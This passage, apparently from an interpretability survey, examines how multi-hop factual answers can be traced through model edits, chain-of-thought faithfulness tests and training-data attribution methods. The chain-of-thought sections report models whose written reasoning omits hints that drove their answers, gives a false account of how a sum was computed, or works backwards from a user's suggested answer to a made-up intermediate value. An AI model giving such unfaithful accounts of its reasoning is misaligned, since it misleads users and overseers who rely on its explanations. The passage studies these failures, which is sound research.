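Suppose the edited model says that spiders have six legs but still answers "8" to the question about webs. The original model may still have identified the spider and then looked up its legs in a deeper layer that the edit did not reach. In that case, the edit was incomplete, and the account of the original computation could be entirely correct. He and colleagues found that the old answer often remains available, still ranking among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after ROME edits.

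The model may also have failed the question before anyone edited it. GPT-J answered fewer than half of MQuAKE's original multi-hop questions correctly, so a wrong answer after an edit doesn't always mean that the edit disrupted the computation. Shi therefore also reports results only for questions that a model answered correctly with its original facts. Models still answered 32–38% of these questions correctly after edits with CaKE, and 68–81% after edits with LEGIBLE. So how robust the original computations appear depends on the editing method.

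A failed edit is informative once the researcher has shown that it changed the relevant lookup. For example, the researcher could take the model's late-layer vector for a spider from the prompt about webs and insert it into the same layer of a prompt about an unnamed animal's legs. If the edited model answers "6" there but still answers "8" to the prompt about webs, the deeper lookup contains the new fact, and the model must be answering the prompt about webs some other way. If it answers "8" to both, the edit did not change the deeper lookup, and the spider may well have been part of the original computation.

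## Does the model's written reasoning show which facts it used?

When told to work step by step, a model may answer the spider question with "The animal that spins webs is a spider. Spiders have eight legs. So the answer is 8." Once the model has written "spider", the bridge entity is part of its input, and the second hop only requires recalling one fact about it. A reader can see the intermediate step without a lens and can look up whether each sentence is true.

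Both facts still come from the weights, though, and the text doesn't show how the model recalled them. The text also identifies the facts behind the answer only if the answer depends on the written sentences. The same text can come from a model that needs the sentence about spiders to reach 8, or from one that reached 8 from the question alone and then wrote sentences that fit.

Many papers assume that a model's written reasoning can be taken as an explanation of its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated the chains as a way to interpret the model. It puts the figure for papers on medical AI at 16 of 42.

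### Changing the text and watching the answer

The common tests alter the written steps and let the model finish. For the spider question, they would work like this:

| Change to the text | Answer if the model needs the written step | Answer if it had already settled on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "spider" with "ant" | 6 | 8 |
| Cut the text before "spider" | often wrong | 8 |
| Replace the text with dots | often wrong | 8 |
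| Reword it ("Webs are the work of spiders") | 8 | 8 |

Having another model reword the reasoning tests whether the choice of words carries information that a human reader would miss. If it does, the answer should get worse after the rewording.

Replacing a written step and cutting the text short can give different results, as can swapping and ablating internal bridges. A model that can answer without written steps will still answer 8 when the text stops early, but it may answer 6 when the text contains "ant", which shows that it uses the text without needing it. If it answers 8 despite "ant", it may have ignored the text, or it may have recalled that spiders spin webs and corrected the mistake. For this reason, Tutek and colleagues distinguish contextual faithfulness, or whether the answer follows from the written text, from parametric faithfulness, or whether the text matches what the model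 draws from its weights.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran all four tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. The table shows five of the eight sets. Its first two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

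| Questions | Text cut | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The better the model did without written steps, the less its answers depended on them. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only a point, so a model can depend on the steps without benefiting much from them.

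One algebra question asks for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. A second model changed 24% to 20% in the written steps. The first model continued from the altered steps and got 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%. The correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%, so the first model was working from the altered text.

Rewording the written steps hardly affected accuracy, and dots in their place did not improve it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the extra tokens alone don't explain why written steps help. This no longer holds for all models, since irrelevant filler improved newer models' two-hop accuracy in Greenblatt's tests. These models can therefore do useful computation while processing text that doesn't mention it.

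### Answers that are settled early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three predictions of the final answer at many points in the text:

- A probe predicted it from the activations so far.
- The model itself had to answer at once, without finishing its reasoning.
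- Another model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it had reached.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

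They call reasoning performative when the answer is settled early. The measure is slightly biased toward this label, because the instructions allowed the reader to give no answer until the text pointed to one. An honest explanation that lists the facts first and the conclusion last would therefore also look performative. A second result doesn't depend on the reader. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so much of the text on the recall questions was unnecessary for the answer.

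Written reasoning can name the facts a model used even if the model didn't need to write it to reach the answer. For example, a model may identify the spider internally, settle on 8, and then write down the two facts it just used. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful, but isn't guaranteed to be.

### Incomplete or false?

Other studies give the model a reason for its answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they built sets of similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the final answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it, so the written reasons could not be the whole explanation. *Reasoning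 Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used hints in a similar way. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both papers found that models often answer based on a hint that their reasoning leaves out.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* repeated the test with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. One hint was the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", with the letter chosen at random from the options the model had not originally picked. Another marked the suggested answer with black squares, and a third put the suggested answer in the prompt's metadata. For every model, question set and hint, the chain of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer.

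The paper argues that such a text may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Suppose a model answers the spider question partly by identifying the spider and partly through a direct association between webs and eight. If it writes only that spiders have eight legs, it omits the direct association but states a fact it did use. If it had used only the direct association, the same sentence would misdescribe how it reached the answer, even though spiders do have eight legs. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) gives a reason to expect omissions. A transformer often follows several routes in parallel, but a text has to present them as a single sequence.

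To separate the two cases, the researchers took the chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. The answer changed for more than 20% of these chains in many settings and for 60% in one, so those chains had affected the answer even though they left out the hint. The paper also reports that a hint can influence the answer through a text that never mentions it. On the spider question, a hint that the answer is 6 might lead the model to write that insects spin webs. The model would then use that sentence to reach 6, but a reader wouldn't learn that the hint had led the model to write it.

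The researchers also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, that chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the rise as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete. But if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would give 89%. A user who reads one explanation would still usually not find the hint in it. For the other two kinds of hint, more samples made little difference.

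Written reasoning can be false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question but gave the hinted answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks without planted hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and support it with a different line of reasoning each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

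### How a model says it added 36 and 59

The best example of a false account comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. One group of features estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

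This is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learns to add separately. The same could be true of facts. If a model answers "8" and a user asks how it knew, it could say "I recognised a spider" because people would give that explanation, whether or not it had identified a spider.

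In this example the model explained itself only after answering, but Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning written before the answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. In another prompt, the user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said that they had got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. It worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8, wrote that as the cosine, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer.

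This case would probably pass the replacement test. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably continue with 3, so the written step would appear to produce the answer. The test can't show that the suggested answer produced the step. Attribution graphs can show this, but Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in the paper are among the successes.

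### Does the written bridge match the internal one?

For a two-hop question, one can compare the bridge entity in the model's written reasoning with the one in its activations. The activations have to come from a run in which the model answers without writing steps. Otherwise, just before the model writes "spider", a lens will show "spider" because it is the next word.

In the comparison described earlier, Bhan and colleagues found the correct bridge more often in explanations than in activations. Some of that difference may be due to the decoder. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained a small adapter that helps a model put its own activations into words. On 500 TwoHopFact prompts that the model answered correctly without written steps, the adapter found the bridge in 455, compared with 282 without training. These figures count a success at any layer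 or position, with ten attempts at each, so some successes could be due to chance. At the best single layer, the adapter found 73% of the bridges. The adapter might also make the first hop itself while producing the description.

The bridge entity a model writes often matches the one it uses internally, but the two can also differ. Shi found this in edited models, which gave a person's new country when asked but often answered the two-hop question as if the old one still applied. If such a model wrote out its steps, it would presumably write the new country and continue correctly from there, so the text would not describe how it answers directly. In models whose edits had worked for two-hop questions, Shi also put the old country back into the activations, which lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

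Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test, described earlier, makes a similar comparison by changing the model's weights. Unlearning a written step changed the model's direct answer for 22–71% of the chains of thought, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and questions, adding a mistake to the text changed the answer less often. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because the model may have had another way to reach the answer. But the figures could also be too high, because the last sentence of a chain of thought often states the answer. Training a model to forget "so the answer is 8" could change the answer without affecting any fact about spiders.

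Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied the internal swap to written steps. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of invented facts and questions with two to six hops, and had it write out each step. They then replaced the activations at one written name with those from a run in which that step led to a different name, leaving the text up to that point unchanged. In 76.9% of cases, the model's final answer was exactly the one that the other name implied. When they inserted the same activations at a random place in the text instead, this happened in about 11% of cases.

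Changing the name in the text gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps. But part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, because they made the swap at layer 8, so the old name could still reach later tokens through the layers below, whereas a text edit changes every layer. The test is also easiest to pass at the last step, where the model only has to repeat the written name as its answer. Because the facts were in the prompt, the results show that models use written intermediate results, but not that they use them to recall facts from their weights.

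*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the words in a model's written reasoning with readouts of its activations over a whole chain of thought, instead of at a single name. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially towards the end. This may help to detect suspicious texts, but similar wording doesn't show which facts the model used.

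### When the model can't do without the steps

Critics of the hint experiments reply that a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 which note that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. One is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examines whether the written reasoning contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, which doesn't require a full account of every influence. METR suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning. If a model can't get from Tesla's age at death to the element with that atomic number without writing the age down, a reader can expect to find the age in the text.

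Models tend to rely less on written steps when they can answer without them. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models relied less on their written steps, and all models relied on them less for easier sums. Boppana and colleagues saw the same tendency on MMLU. The final answer was readable early in the text for the full DeepSeek-R1, but only in the second half for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

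Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane seem to have found the opposite. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B responded as predicted to only 54.8% of the swaps, and its rate fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed at 75–79%. But the facts were invented, so the larger model had no stored answers to use instead. The smaller model was also worse at the task, producing a correct, properly formatted answer in only 120 of 250 runs. A swap counted as a success only if the model completed all the remaining hops correctly, so some of the smaller model's failures may be ordinary mistakes rather than signs that it ignored its own text.

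As models improve, they can answer more multi-hop questions about real facts without writing out the steps. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra always got Subramani's question about Belgrade's airport right, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed. If both wrote out the inventor's name and the number of letters in it, Sol would probably have needed those steps, while Astra might have had the answer before it wrote the first one. A researcher can test whether a model needs the steps for a particular question by asking it repeatedly for the answer alone. Repeated failure is good evidence that the written steps contributed something, but a model that answers correctly may or may not have used the same facts internally.

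## Can an answer be traced to the training documents behind it?

A model that answers "8" to the spider question learned from its training data that spiders spin webs and have eight legs. If researchers could find the documents it learned these facts from, they could cite a sentence as evidence, much as an extractive rationale uses part of the prompt.

A document *supports* the answer if it states the fact, and it *influenced* the answer if training on it changed the probability that the model gives to "8". An encyclopedia entry on spiders supports the answer, but it may have changed that probability very little if the model had already seen the same sentence thousands of times. A page about octopus toys that keeps repeating "eight legs" may have made "8" more likely without mentioning spiders.

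### Searching the training text

The simplest approach is to search for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Their system searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response. It relies on an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The search has four main steps:

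1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches that are long and contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

If a model writes "Spiders have eight legs", exact matching will find pages containing that sentence, but if the model answers only "8", there is almost nothing to search for. Exact matching also misses sources that word the same fact differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program broke the matches into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

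Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither proof of a causal effect nor supporting evidence. For example, "Spiders have eight legs" would match even a page that goes on to deny it. This kind of search also doesn't examine the model, so it can't show whether the model learned a fact from a document or the document merely repeats it.

### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let L(z) be the model's loss on a training document z, which is high when the model finds the text improbable, and let L(q) be its loss on the answer to a question q. Then

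influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the document changes with each of the model's weights. Training on the document moves the weights against this gradient. If the gradient for the question points in a similar direction, the same step also makes the answer more probable.

H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the training data constrains the weights, so removing one document hardly changes them. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore reduces the contribution of those directions. If the score is positive, removing the document should make the answer less probable, raising the loss on it by about the score divided by N, the number of training documents.

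Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient for the question is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (3, 0) and document B has (0, 3). Without the Hessian, A scores 6 and B scores 3. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, A's score falls to 0.6 while B's stays at 3, so B is the more influential document.

The Hessian for a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues approximate it in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by treating layers as independent and considering only the MLP weights. Even so, ranking all the training documents for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining the model, so they used a sample of 5 million documents.

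Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a method called TrackStar to a whole training set. It compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers and compares gradients by direction, ignoring their lengths. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well the scores work.

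### Do influential documents state the fact?

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, set up the first quantitative test. They fine-tuned mT5 on sentences labelled with the facts they express, then examined facts it had learned only during this training. For each fact, a tracing method had to pick out from a few hundred candidates the sentences that stated it. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if a correct sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if the first correct one is always second.

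On real facts, BM25 reached 0.78 without access to the model, and the best method that used the model reached 0.68. On invented facts about invented entities, a gradient method scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The model may have been close to producing some of the real facts beforehand, which leaves little influence to detect, and the real questions shared more words with the sentences that answered them.

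The test also counts some useful documents as errors, because its labels mostly cover sentences that state a fact outright. For example, a model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu.

Chang and colleagues therefore measured support and influence separately. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters and traced 5,415 facts through all of its training text. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability. The last column shows the average change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

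| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of passages stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. The test of that effect (last column) favours TrackStar, however, because TrackStar compares gradients at the end of training and the test takes a gradient step from that same point. The test also measures what one more passage adds, which may be very little for a fact the model learned long before, even if the original passages mattered a great deal at the time.

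Many of TrackStar's passages contained only one of the names in the fact. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a political scientist also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. For the fact linking Cadillac and Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics, which looks like noise. As models grew larger and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often.

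### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with mathematical ones that models answered step by step, such as (7 − 4) · 7. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 40 questions of each type per model. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's questions, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

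Some of the missing answers did appear in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents containing the result of an intermediate step, but none of these documents ranked among the top 500. Influential documents tended to demonstrate the method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating it on 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and on all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others.

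A two-hop question about stored facts resembles both types. The model needs two particular facts, but it may also need to have learned from other texts how to use one fact to look up another. The arithmetic results do not show whether learning to do this leaves similar traces, because those models wrote out their steps and could calculate each result.

### What happens when the documents are gone?

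Newer studies remove documents and retrain the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small GPT-2-style models on text with and without the sentences that mention both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mention just one of the two, unless that entity was very common. For the models trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on 3,221 facts with enough support in the text fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%.

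This small drop is the net result of larger changes. The full model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or roughly 40%. The filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to weaker competition between answers, as when "Warsaw" becomes rare in the training text and the model no longer ranks it above "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

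They then tested influence functions on the facts that only the full model knew. With the most consistent method, 66% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were as short as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Removing sentences had made the model fail on these facts, so the training data should have contained influential sentences for the method to identify. But the filter had also removed many sentences with only one entity, so some of those may have helped the model.

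In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of pretraining for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They chose facts that the model had first learned at the end of a stretch and replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object. Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points higher than a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which made up 17 to 44% of the text.

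Documents from earlier in training may explain part of what remained. Nadkarni and colleagues also mention the possibility of a chain of relations across several documents, none of which contains both entities. A model that learns a fact this way has in effect made two hops.

### Two facts, several documents

Four kinds of training document could influence a model's answer to the question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". An album review says that Stevie Wonder sang the song. A biography says that his mother is Lula. A third text may state directly that the mother of the song's singer is Lula. Texts that mention neither Stevie Wonder nor Lula may also help the model learn to combine such facts if they refer to "the mother of the singer of" another song.

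A researcher who already knows the bridge entity can find the first three kinds with text search, but there is no obvious way to find the fourth with it. An influence function could in principle find all four. One of TrackStar's examples comes close to a two-hop trace. The question was about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. To answer "Dutch", the model also needs to connect Amsterdam with Dutch, but so many texts do this that probably no single one stands out.

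Even if the review and the biography ranked first and second, this would not show that the model had used them together. Each score estimates the effect of removing one document while all the others stay. In this invented example, the review and the biography are the only sources for their facts, and the table gives the probability of "Lula":

| Training data | The facts form a chain | Each document helps separately |
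|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | 60% |
| Without the review | 35% | 35% |
| Without the biography | 35% | 35% |
| Without both | 35% | 10% |

In the first case, removing either document breaks the chain, so removing the other as well makes no difference. The remaining 35% comes from other associations. In the second case, the review might link the song with Stevie Wonder's family in general, while the biography makes "Lula" a more likely answer to any question about a mother. Removing either document alone has the same effect in both cases, so only removing both distinguishes them.

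The usual score for a group of documents adds up the individual scores, so it would predict a drop of 50 points in both cases. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes a similar error with near-duplicates. Two near-duplicates both look influential, even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. The paper proposes an extra term for each pair of documents. But a sample of 5 million documents contains about 12.5 trillion pairs, so a researcher would first have to narrow down the candidates. Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure them, because two effects that add up in the model's raw output scores generally do not add up as probabilities.

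### Retraining for a two-hop question

Removing whole groups of documents could reveal more than removing single ones. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) distinguishes three ways a model could answer two-hop questions, and works out which facts each would need in training. The model could memorise composed answers, keep a separate store of facts for each hop, or use one store for both hops. The table applies this to "Superstition". Each row also removes everything in the rows above it, and each entry gives the answer the retrained model should produce if it works in the way described.

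| Also removed from training | Memorised answer | Separate store for each hop | One store used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that give the composed answer | wrong | right | right |
| Other texts that use his mother as a second hop | wrong | wrong | right |
| Plain statements of who his mother is | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The second row would cover phrases such as "the mother of the man who wrote 'Sir Duke'", another Stevie Wonder song. These predictions assume that the model learns to use its stores perfectly. After each of the first two removals, the researcher would also have to check that the model still answers questions about each single fact correctly.

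Texts that teach a model to combine facts need a separate test, because each one probably contributes very little. Karmim and colleagues ran a small version of this test by leaving one group of invented people out of all two-hop training text. In a similar experiment about relationships between people, *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) varied the mixture of single facts and multi-hop examples. Each test question used at least one fact that never appeared in the multi-hop examples. Models did better with a mixture than with either kind of text alone, so the multi-hop examples evidently helped with questions whose answers they did not contain. The models' best accuracy fell as the researchers withheld more facts from those examples.

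Small effects are hard to measure this way in a large model. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated exactly the same stretch of training, and they attribute the differences to noise from spreading the work over many processors. They therefore ran each experiment on facts five times.

Retraining also produces a different model. If the new model still answers "Lula" when trained without the composed statements, it can evidently produce the answer without them, but the original may have memorised the answer from those statements without using the bridge.
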